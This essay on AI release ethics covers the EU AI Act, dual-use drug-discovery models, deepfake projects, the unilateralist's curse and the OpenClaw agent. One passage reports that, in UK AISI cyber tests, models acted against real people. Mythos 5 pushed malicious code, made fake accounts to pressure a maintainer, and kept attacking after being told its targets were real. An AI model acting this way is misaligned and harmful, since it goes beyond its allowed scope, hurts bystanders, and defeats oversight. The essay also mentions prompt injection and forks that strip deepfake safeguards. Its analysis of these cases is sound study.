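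The research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act doesn't apply if the system has any other purpose. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reads it as a narrow exception that does not cover everything a company runs internally. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't qualify just because scientists use it. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a developer supplies the system to others as part of its business, even if they pay nothing. A company that offered Europeans a free research preview today would almost certainly be placing the system on the market, whatever it called the release.

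A developer testing a system on real people before that point must follow other rules. Tests outside the laboratory of uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, generally need an approved plan and the participants' informed consent. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must normally finish within six months. These conditions are much closer to what "experiment" means in medicine.

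All four releases happened before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so none of them tested these limits. Google's missing card was covered by voluntary promises, which a company can interpret for itself.

### When safety research creates the hazard

Even people with good reasons for an experiment can create a hazard by running it. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Urbina worked for a small American company that used machine learning to look for medicines and to predict which molecules would be poisonous, so that chemists could avoid them. Before a conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's researchers had their model propose toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands, including some known chemical weapons.

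Urbina and his colleagues made none of the substances and withheld the details. Turning a prediction into a working weapon would still require making the molecule, which is difficult and often illegal. The most disturbing part of their account is how little they had thought about misuse before the invitation, despite years in the field. The exercise was a useful warning because it took few resources and used tools they already had. But publishing it also showed others that it could be done, and nobody has measured whether the article prevented more misuse than it inspired. Urbina and his colleagues concluded that developers should control access to such models.

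The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more direct failure in July 2026 while comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what a capable attacker could achieve with the models. Other evaluators commonly used the same settings.

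In ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs, although a sample that small could contain no cases even if the true rate were one run in fifteen. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. As in Shambaugh's case, an open-source maintainer had to deal with an experiment they had never agreed to join.

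The activity had been going on intermittently since 25 July, three days before a general security alarm caught it. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. AISI's staff stopped every run within about an hour of noticing. A mistake in some of the instructions had led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but this doesn't fully explain what happened, since in some runs the model went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed.

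AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the error Merton described in 1936 of assuming that what worked before will keep working. Nobody at AISI was trying to escape a rule. But because the exercise was a test, staff gave the most capable models more freedom and fewer safeguards than a commercial product would have had, even though the models could reach the real internet.

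A sealed environment can reveal this behaviour, so AISI might have learned the same thing more safely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later rebuilt the situation in simulation, and Mythos 5 again attacked frequently. In its written reasoning it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that it kept attacking after being told that the targets were real. In July, though, nobody knew to look for this behaviour, and evaluators had a good reason to prefer the real internet, since a model that detects a simulation may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to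 count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic had already reported, on 30 July, three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations. The models reached the internet through a mistake in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI investigated its own incident more openly than most developers in this section have investigated their mistakes. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of the work around the start of October. AISI also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have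 missed, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

### The case for limited public use

Developers have a serious argument for releasing unfinished systems. They cannot predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and the most important faults may appear only in ordinary use. OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". In the ChatGPT launch post, it said lessons from earlier releases had helped it reduce harmful and untruthful outputs, and it asked particularly for reports of harm in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". Supporters add that gradual releases give schools, employers and governments time to adjust while the systems are still fairly weak, whereas a company that waited to perfect its system in secret might suddenly release something far more powerful.

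Microsoft's preview of its Bing chatbot partly worked. Microsoft opened the chatbot to people from a waiting list in February 2023, and within days testers who held very long conversations with it were getting hostile or lovesick replies. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting for entertainment, and it soon limited each conversation to five exchanges. But a user in an earlier, smaller test had complained of similar rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, and apparently nobody who could fix the fault had taken notice.

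How large a preview needs to be depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 conversations. A laboratory test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of showing it, while 30,000 conversations have about a 95% chance. In general, if the fault has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Further conversations reveal little more about whether the fault exists, but people continue to encounter it. A million conversations would produce about 100 cases, and a hundred million about 10,000.

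The developer also has to hear about the fault. If the fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and only a fraction *q* of those cases leads to a report, the developer needs about 3/(*pq*) conversations for a 95% chance of receiving one. By then, about 3/*q* cases will have occurred, however rare the fault is. If one case in a hundred is reported, that is about 300 cases, which may be acceptable for a bad film recommendation but plainly isn't for a dangerous dose of medicine. Better reporting reduces this number, so OpenAI's offer of up to $500 in credits for useful feedback was sensible.

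The argument for previews holds when a developer limits the number of users and raises the limit in stages, because rarer faults take more conversations to appear. OpenAI set no limit that kept ChatGPT's user numbers near even its staff's highest guess. The developer must also be able to withdraw the system. Meta could switch off the Galactica demo, but neither Meta nor Kilcher could recall copies of their models that people had already downloaded. The possible harm must also be mild enough that a few cases are tolerable, which rules out using the public to discover whether a model helps people make weapons. Previews are also poor at finding slow harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because these may take months to appear however many people use the system.

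Restricting who can use a system can help, though developers sometimes loosen other protections when they do. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, and according to iTnews, it lacks the safety filters built into the company's generally available Fable 5. That may be reasonable if Anthropic chooses its customers well, because defenders need a model that will discuss attacks.

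Limiting users works less well for agents, because the people at risk may not be users. Only one person ran the agent MJ Rathbun, but it could approach any open-source project on the internet. Developers who preview an agent also need to limit the websites and people it can reach, and have someone watching who can stop it.

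## The beliefs that technology is neutral and that someone else would build it

Developers can limit who uses a system and what it will do, but they are unlikely to set such limits if they think doing so isn't their job or wouldn't work. Two common beliefs lead to those conclusions. Technological neutrality is the belief that a tool is neither good nor bad and that only its users are responsible for what they do with it. Technological inevitability is the belief that a technology will arrive no matter what any one developer does.

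These beliefs conflict. If tools are neutral, people control technology completely, though only through how they choose to use it, whereas if technology is inevitable, it follows its own course and nobody controls it. *Technology: Autonomous Or Neutral* (1990), a philosophy article that criticises both views, points out that both still assign scientists and engineers little moral responsibility for their inventions. That may be why some developers hold both. A developer who admits that a tool's design encourages misuse can still say that a rival would have built the same thing.

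### A deepfake project with rules

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of how developers use these beliefs. It draws on interviews with eleven people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. They included developers, moderators and users. The software descended from code posted anonymously on Reddit. More than 500 people were often online at once in the project's chat server and message board.

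The project's leaders did not want people to use it for abuse. Their public statement praised artistic, educational and political uses and refused support for non-consensual or illegal ones. Anyone who discussed pornography in the project's forums could expect an immediate ban. The leaders had reason to worry, because a 2019 survey that Widder and colleagues cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The survey covered posted videos, so it doesn't show what share of this project's users were making such pornography.

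When discussing restrictions on the software itself, participants often appealed to "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The project used the GNU General Public License, which grants this freedom and requires anyone who distributes an altered version to do so on the same terms. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, said of the lack of restrictions that "we can't do anything about that". By the time of the interviews, the choice was effectively irreversible because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. A moderator added that giving up open source would "kill the project" and deprive it of "free help", so the licence also benefited the leaders.

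The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block pornography, or a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against restrictions because anybody with the source code could "just rip it out again". One leader also feared that users would move to a fork, a separately developed copy of the project, with no ethical guidelines or moderators. This worry was reasonable, but the leaders' ban on pornography in the forums had the same drawback, since people they turned away could join a less scrupulous community, and they thought that ban worthwhile anyway.

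Several participants described the software as just a tool. One said that blaming the project would be like blaming "the people that make the paint and the canvas". Others compared the software to Photoshop. One of them accepted that face-swapping was more powerful and could do more harm, but still thought its use should be left to each person's conscience.

Participants also thought that stopping would achieve nothing. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said, and another spoke of "the steam engine that is progress". One leader said that somebody had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but that they would otherwise have used another app, since finding one takes far less work than making a face swap. He also said that such software would exist whether or not he took part.

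One participant was more hopeful about built-in limits. He said that people who want to make abusive pornography aren't very interested in how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought technical restrictions "would stop a lot of people already", even though very good programmers could remove them. Others believed the program's difficulty was already keeping out people with bad intentions. If they were right, the tool's design affects how much harm people do with it, which is hard to reconcile with leaving everything to the user's conscience. The leaders would also have been weakening a safeguard by working to make the software easier to use and its results more realistic.

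### Refusing help and reading crash reports

The leaders discouraged abuse mainly by refusing technical support. One called this the "best" control they had, and leaders recalled banning people who asked for help with videos that broke the rules. Refusing support was consistent with Freedom 0, because a volunteer can decline to teach someone without stopping that person from running the program. But the leader who called it the best control admitted that people making prohibited videos wouldn't tell the project about them.

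One leader reported learning of pornographic uses of the software from crash logs, which users send in when a program fails. "I try not to read what those are," he said, because the content was unimportant for what he was doing. He recognised that someone could argue he should ban these users as soon as he saw the logs, but he wanted to improve the software and the reports helped him do it. He fixed the faults that interrupted the work of pornography makers, even though he refused to help them in the forums.

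In his defence, a ban from the forums would not have removed the program from anyone's computer, and users might reasonably object to a developer searching their error reports for evidence of misconduct. Still, he could no longer say he didn't know about the harm. At first he had failed to look for it, but now he had seen some of it and carried on, and his belief that he couldn't stop it made that easier.

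Outside pressure had already changed what the project did. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub, the code-hosting site, had required users to log in to see its page. One leader said the public ethics statement was a response to these restrictions. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login requirement. Another leader remembered the statement as a spontaneous agreement, saying "We just all happened to be in the same place". Both accounts could be true, since a threat to a project's reputation may prompt people to publish views they already hold.

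The leaders thought the platforms had treated them unfairly. A competing project linked directly to a pornography site, whose forums offered technical support, and apparently faced no such restrictions. Widder and colleagues recommend that platforms publish clear standards and enforce them consistently. Their interviews show that platforms can change a project's public conduct, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer people made abusive videos afterwards.

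### What eleven interviews can show

Eleven interviews can uncover the common reasons in a group. If one developer in five held a particular belief, a random sample of eleven would have about a 91% chance of including at least one who did. But this sample wasn't random. The researchers chose the project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and the participants volunteered in response to a message one of its leaders posted. All eleven were men. They were probably more thoughtful about misuse than the average deepfake developer, which makes the remarks about crash logs more striking. It also means the study can't provide a reliable estimate of how common any belief is.

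Interviews also cannot establish that the beliefs caused the decisions. A person who enjoys building face-swapping software and wants to continue has a motive to believe that stopping would be pointless. One check is to ask what would change the person's mind. Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because of the German threat and left once that threat had gone, so his reason passes this check. A developer who says someone else would build the system should similarly be able to name the rival and say what they would do if that rival shut down.

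Maria Pawelec later interviewed professionals to learn what the engineers and companies behind deepfakes believe, how well they understand the technology's effects and what part ethics plays in their daily work, according to the University of Tübingen's *Decent deepfakes?* (2024). Professionals are a useful comparison because many of them can't blame misuse on an open-source licence. As one of the volunteers in the earlier study pointed out, a company that processes videos on its own servers can filter out nude pictures. If people in such companies also say that misuse is beyond their control, open-source licensing can't be the whole explanation.

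### The philosophical dispute about neutrality

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether values can be part of an object or only of the people who use it. The best-known case for values in objects comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that Robert Moses, the planner of much of New York's road system, had built unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses could not pass under them. Black New Yorkers who relied on buses would have had trouble reaching the beaches. If Winner was right, the bridges continued to have a discriminatory effect without any further decision by anyone. Historians have disputed the story, but the argument depends only on whether somebody could build such a bridge.

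Joseph Pitt gave the most explicit defence of neutrality in 2014, partly in reply to Winner. As Boaz Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt holds that values are embedded in an object in a meaningful sense only if people can identify them by examining it. Because people cannot do that, he concludes that objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. Pitt imagines looking for Moses's values in a drawing of an overpass and finding only a number for its height. On the real bridge he sees bricks and stones, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He adds that one object can mean different things to different people. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career.

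Miller rejects both steps. A value can be present without anyone seeing it, and he thinks hidden values are often the most effective. A law keeping Black people off the beaches would probably have met opposition, but few drivers notice the height of a bridge. Similarly, cities fit benches with high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down, and most other people take the bars for granted. Miller also argues that people can often identify values if they investigate. The design documents for one computer game that teaches girls to program, for example, list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.

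Miller then proposes that an object embodies a value if it has features that it needs to perform a value-laden function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Heyndels (2023) agrees that some technologies are value-laden but thinks Miller's criticism of Pitt's first step fails.

Miller's test is easier to apply to some deepfake software than to others. In 2019 a developer released DeepNude, which turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), it only worked on images of women. It is hard to think of a reasonable justification for that design other than making fake nudes of women. A general face-swapping program is harder to classify, because the same features can put an actress's face into pornography or an actor's face on a stunt double. The test gives no answer there. Passing it is enough to show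 that an object embodies a value, but failing it doesn't prove that the object is neutral.

Another argument against neutrality is that a tool changes the person holding it. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek writes that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller is cautious about this argument because people's experiences differ so much. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military job and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger. A developer who releases a tool to everyone will reach both kinds of people, so one user's harmless experience is little evidence of the total effect.

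The dispute over whether technology is neutral matters less for a developer's responsibility than either side's slogans suggest. Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind, and he thinks the values belong to those people, who include the developer. Even if a face-swapping program contains no values, somebody decided to build it, left out the filter and chose whom to give it to. Design also makes some uses easier than others, as Widder pointed out in an interview with the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software. You can throw a gun like a frisbee, and you can kill someone with a frisbee, but each is badly designed for the other's job. A developer can often predict which uses a design will make easier.

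Paint makers have a good defence against blame for offensive pictures because most people use paint harmlessly and no change to the recipe would prevent such pictures. Developers who use that defence need to show that both points are also true of their software.

### How much harm a release adds

The claim that someone else would build it is partly factual, so it can be tested with numbers. Suppose a tool is used harmfully 1,000 times a month, and a rival would certainly release an equivalent in six months. Releasing the first tool now still adds 6,000 harmful uses, even though the rival's release was inevitable.

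A developer is seldom certain when a rival will release a similar system. Suppose the rival is equally likely to appear in six months or in two years. If the developer's release leads to 1,000 harmful uses a month until then, it adds 6,000 in the first case and 24,000 in the second, an average of 15,000. The expected addition is the monthly harm multiplied by the average wait for a rival, and a small chance of a very long wait can raise that average a lot. People tend to give the most likely date instead. Even without any special reason for delay, if a rival that has not yet appeared has the same chance of appearing each month, and an even chance of appearing within six months, the average wait is almost nine months.

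The leaders of the deepfake project had a stronger version of the argument, because rival tools already existed. The harm a tool adds then depends on how many of the people who misuse it would otherwise have used a rival. If 90% would have, the tool adds only 100 harmful uses a month rather than 1,000. But if the other 10% would still not have switched after five years, the total reaches 6,000, as many as in the first example. The leader who thought election manipulators would have found another app was probably right, but people acting on a passing impulse may give up more easily.

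The same calculation applies to a filter that determined users can remove. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Widder called such a restriction "a speed bump" and suggested that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter to the women affected. If there were 1,000 harmful uses a month, that would prevent 1,200 a year. Nobody knows whether the real figure would be higher or lower, because the project never added the filter and measured its effect.

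Developers who argue that someone else would build the same tool also tend to apply the argument only to its harms, when it applies equally to its benefits. If a rival would have released the tool in six months, the developer can take credit for only six months of its benefits. If the tool does twice as much harm as good each month, a shorter lead over the rival makes the release matter less, but it is still harmful overall. To justify releasing it, the developer has to show that their version will be safer than the rival's or will keep the rival's off the market. AI companies often argue this way when they say it is better for them to build a powerful system than to leave it to someone careless.

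This reasoning causes a further problem when many people share it. If ten developers are ready to release the same tool tomorrow, each can truthfully say that staying out alone would change nothing, yet if all ten stayed out, there would be 1,000 fewer harmful uses every month. Widder and colleagues found participants who saw other projects as "competitors" and the work as a race, which made a joint decision to stop seem impossible. This looks like a good argument for a law or a platform rule, since either can apply to all ten at once. Most participants who discussed regulation drew the opposite conclusion, saying that bad actors would ignore it. Some certainly would, but a rule can reduce harm without stopping everyone.

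Volunteers also affect how quickly a technology improves. The leader who said face-swapping software was coming anyway was speeding up its development by working on it in his spare time. Widder agreed that deepfake software would "to an extent" have continued to improve without any particular project, but perhaps not as fast. Open-source projects are often short of help, so a skilled person can slow one down by working on something else.

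### DeepNude and GPT-2

DeepNude's anonymous developer used nearly all of these arguments. In June 2019 the developer told Vice that the project had started from curiosity, that people could get similar results with Photoshop, and that someone else would have made it within a year. If it would have taken someone else a full year, the release would have added 12,000 harmful uses at the hypothetical rate of 1,000 a month.

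The developer withdrew DeepNude within days of Vice's report, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. By then others had copies, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* records that the software was soon on GitHub too. In 2020 Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, reported that a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women and appeared to run on a version of DeepNude. So the "someone else" in this case didn't have to invent anything, and because DeepNude was already available to copy, nobody can now find out how long an independent rival would have taken to build it.

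OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied the risks. In August, two recent master's students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of similar size that they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. They argued that their work wasn't unique, so others could do the same. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

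The prediction that someone else would build GPT-2 came true in about six months, when Gokaslan and Cohen replicated it. But OpenAI had already published a description of its methods, shown that a model of this size worked, and made the model famous with its warnings. Others therefore took six months to repeat an announced success, and they might have taken considerably longer if OpenAI had said nothing.

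Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had tried to replicate the model before them and planned to publish his version. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. His model was also weaker than the original, so withholding it may have made little difference. But his decision shows that someone who can build a system may still choose not to release it, and that talking to others can sometimes change a person's plans. People who predict that a system will inevitably be built usually count how many people have the skill and money to build it, but don't consider how many of them would decide against it.

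Whether OpenAI was right to wait is a separate question from whether others could catch up. The value of a six-month delay depends on how much harm the system would have done in that time. The lack of known misuse suggests that delaying GPT-2 prevented little, although people who misuse a text generator rarely announce it and the full model was not public for most of that time. OpenAI did not have this evidence in February 2019. A cautious release is easier to criticise afterwards, when nothing has happened, but the staged approach at least let OpenAI look for trouble before it released the largest version as open weights, after which it could no longer change its plans.

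### The case for open tools

Openness can also expose harms that closed software hides. One of the deepfake volunteers described a closed-source face-swapping app whose developer had secretly made it mine cryptocurrency on customers' computers. Anyone can inspect open code for such tricks, and for biases or privacy leaks that the developer never noticed. Widder and colleagues call these implementation harms, because a better-built version of the software would not cause them, and they think open source deals with them well.

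Openness also gives more people abilities that would otherwise belong to large companies and universities. The project's leaders wanted ordinary people to be able to use machine learning, and one professional thought a free program could match the work of big visual-effects firms. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), a paper about a popular face-swapping tool, describes the tool's value for film production and argues that realistic fakes may encourage researchers to design better detectors. Some volunteers went further and said common, obvious deepfakes would "inoculate" the public by teaching people not to trust every video.

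Encryption is the best historical example for defenders of open tools. An interviewer for the Open Source Initiative recalled that the United States long treated strong encryption as a weapon. For years people outside the country couldn't get the better versions, which made online commerce there less safe. Criminals and terrorists use encryption, but almost everyone who banks or shops online depends on it. A developer in the 1990s who refused to publish encryption software for fear of misuse would have withheld a very valuable tool.

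Freedom 0 also has a practical justification. Modern programs combine hundreds of open-source components. If each component's author could forbid uses they disliked, a developer using those components would have to follow hundreds of sets of restrictions, some of which would conflict. Authors in different countries would also disagree about what counts as abuse. A government with the power to make software filter out pornography could use the same power to suppress satire of its leaders.

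These are strong arguments for letting people read and share code, but they support unrestricted face-swapping tools less well. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and weakening it for criminals usually weakens it for everybody. A filter against pornography would barely restrict most film-makers and satirists, and it would protect other people, who never chose to be in the video. Inoculating viewers against fakes doesn't protect those people, because a woman in a fake pornographic video can lose her job or become ill from the distress even if every viewer knows it is fake.

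The freedom to inspect code is also separate from the freedom to use it for any purpose, although open-source licences grant both. Since the 2010s, a movement called Ethical Source has promoted licences that keep code readable but forbid certain uses. These licences raise the problem of conflicting moral codes, and they are unlikely to deter someone willing to make abusive pornography. They may work better on companies, which have lawyers and something to lose. Widder and colleagues suggest that researchers study who adopts such licences and what happens next. A project that prefers to remain fully open can still include a filter that is on by default, which users can remove if they know how and are willing to make the effort.

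## Releases by one person or team that cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall code or model weights once they are published. Copies of DeepNude kept circulating after its developer withdrew the program. The first person or team to publish therefore decides for everyone. If nineteen teams think a model is too dangerous to publish and a twentieth disagrees, the twentieth can still publish it.

### Why the most optimistic team decides

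When each person in a group can take an action that affects all the others, and each follows their own judgment, the action will happen more often than it should, even if everyone wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose *n* groups each have the same dangerous model, and each independently has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all of them withhold it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, the chance of release is 5% with one group, 23% with five and 64% with twenty, even though the groups are no less careful.

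Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because the other bidders all thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the group that releases a model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

The unilateralist's curse matters most when a system's harm is real but debatable. Hardly anyone would misjudge an obvious catastrophe, and if each of twenty groups has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, there is only a 2% chance that any of them releases the system. The risk grows over time because a group can reverse a decision to hold back but not a decision to publish. If each of the twenty has a 1% chance every year of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 63%, assuming the decisions are independent.

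Real developers' judgments are correlated because they read the same papers and talk to one another. If all twenty groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken release would be 5%, the same as for one group. If they all followed one influential report half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 35%. Correlated judgments make it less likely that one group will err alone, but when the shared belief is wrong, no group will object.

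Sharing evidence helps more than simply agreeing, because it can make each judgment more accurate. If discussion halved *p* to 2.5%, the chance of release among twenty independent groups would fall from 64% to 40%. Requiring at least two groups to favour release would reduce the original 64% to 26%, and requiring three would reduce it to about 8%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. The EA Forum's entry on the curse suggests discussing the action with others first, deciding as a group or deferring to the other members. Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 after talking to other people. Two other former students published theirs anyway, so a voluntary norm works only if everyone able to release the system follows it.

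A group can also correct for the unilateralist's curse by itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that decision-makers who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape the curse. Before publishing, a team could ask why nobody else has done so. Others may have seen a danger or just never had the idea, and a hobbyist will rarely know which.

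The same arithmetic can work against useful releases. Suppose any one of twenty reviewers can block a tool that would do a lot of good. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 64% chance that somebody blocks it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Whistleblowers also act alone, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them.

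The number of people who must agree to a release should depend on whether a mistake could be reversed. A team that wrongly holds back a model can release it a month later, losing a month of benefits, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to require more agreement for open weights than for a hosted product, but not to give every reviewer a veto.

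### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years on his own software company, published a personal AI agent in November 2025 without needing anyone's permission. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. Binns (2026) describes it as a "weekend project" by a single developer. According to the project's own account, Steinberger was annoyed that no such agent existed, so he prompted an AI to write it.

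Users install OpenClaw on their own computers and send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, it can sort email, manage a calendar, run scripts and browse the web. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* adds that it can execute commands, manage files and act on websites the user can access. An assistant needs much of this access to be useful, but an agent that reads strangers' messages while holding its owner's passwords is open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read.

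Interest in OpenClaw grew suddenly after a post on Hacker News in late January 2026, and the project gained 25,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, in a single day. Willison (2026) noted that by mid-February, less than three months after the first code appeared, it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors. Stars measure interest rather than use. A better indication of exposure is a count by the security company Censys, quoted in SecurityWeek, which found 21,639 copies directly on the public internet on 31 January. That count leaves out copies that outsiders couldn't reach, and it doesn't show whether anyone had broken into the exposed ones.

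Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a serious flaw in the same month. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports that a malicious website could steal a user's authentication token, which works like a temporary password, and take full control. Users had also begun to share "skills", add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* reports around 6,000 of them in a catalogue with no filtering or moderation. GitLab's database of security advisories lists many smaller flaws, including one that could let someone impersonate a user's Telegram bot.

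Steinberger warned that OpenClaw was a "hobby project" and not meant for non-technical users. The warning was honest, but the design made OpenClaw easy for those users to run. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could now use an agent without writing code. When non-technical people began installing it, Steinberger said "the cat's out of the bag" and went back to building, according to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a hostile account. He couldn't remove their copies, but he could still choose the default behavior of the next version, which most of them would probably install.

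In February Steinberger joined OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on OpenClaw, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had contacted him personally, and that he chose OpenAI for access to the "latest toys". In the post announcing his move, he called OpenClaw a "playground project" and said his original goal had been "to have fun and inspire people". He now wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety. He evidently didn't think OpenClaw was ready for users like her, but many people with no more technical knowledge could already install it.

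For a while, volunteers ran the project and struggled to keep up with it (Osawa and Drew, *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*). In the summer of 2026 it became a nonprofit foundation with paid staff and major donors that included OpenAI. The foundation says that Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". NVIDIA and Microsoft have built products on the software. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Steinberger was still at OpenAI in October, when he claimed to have used $10 million worth of AI processing in a month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). At the project's first anniversary in November, its chief architect, Vincent Koc, was courting large companies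 (ClawBeat, 2026, *OpenClaw at one*).

OpenClaw clearly shows how one person's decision can affect many others, including the Matplotlib volunteer whom the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun attacked. It is weaker evidence for the unilateralist's curse, because nobody knows how many developers considered publishing such an agent and decided against it, and nobody has weighed the total harm against the total benefit. The earlier agent AutoGPT caused similar excitement in April 2023, so somebody would probably have released something like OpenClaw eventually, but Steinberger decided the timing and how much protection the first users had.

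### What people do with published code and models

The best evidence about what happens to published tools comes from deepfakes, because people who misuse the tools discuss it openly. MrDeepFakes, a website that has since closed, grew out of a community that Reddit banned in 2018. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) found about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on the site in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. They also read 1,229 posts in 25 threads of guides and tutorials to learn how members made the videos.

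Members relied heavily on other people's published work. Forum discussions linked to 141 GitHub repositories, 60 of which were directly connected to a total of 43 academic papers, the newest published that same year. Most of the researchers presumably never imagined this audience. However, Han and colleagues report that the maintainer of DeepFaceLab (the favourite tool) and several co-authors on the paper about it appeared to be active on the forum, yet neither version of the paper directly discussed sexual deepfakes.

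Roop, a program that swaps faces with one click, included controls against explicit images. Han and colleagues found nine forks of it, seven of which bypassed those controls. One of them, Rope, also added a graphical interface that made the program easier to use. Roop's developers later stopped maintaining it, but that had no effect on the forks. The researchers also found workarounds on the forum for three of nine similar tools whose makers described them as safe for work, and members may have shared others privately.

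The deepfake volunteers interviewed by Widder and colleagues had thought their best control was to refuse technical support for abusive projects. The MrDeepFakes forum also undermined that control by giving people another place to get help. On the forum, 81% of question threads got a reply, and the median wait was 3.4 hours. People with accounts less than 45 days old started 39% of those threads.

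Experienced users also teach beginners on other sites. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes members of deepfake communities moving readily between Reddit, 4chan, Telegram and other services. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 comments posted on 4chan in the second half of 2025 and found 156 shared files for adapting image models to imitate 141 female celebrities. The study linked people who taught others to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making such images. Only about 4% of the comments carried a username, so the 56.3% figure probably describes an unusually committed minority.

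Abusers still need some resources that a company can withdraw. Many MrDeepFakes members used Google's free Colab service for processing power until Google banned deepfake training there in May 2022. Some evaded the ban by copying the code under a new name, while others had to look for paid services or buy hardware. Han and colleagues concluded from members' comments that such obstacles raise the cost and may discourage less skilled people, though they didn't measure how many gave up.

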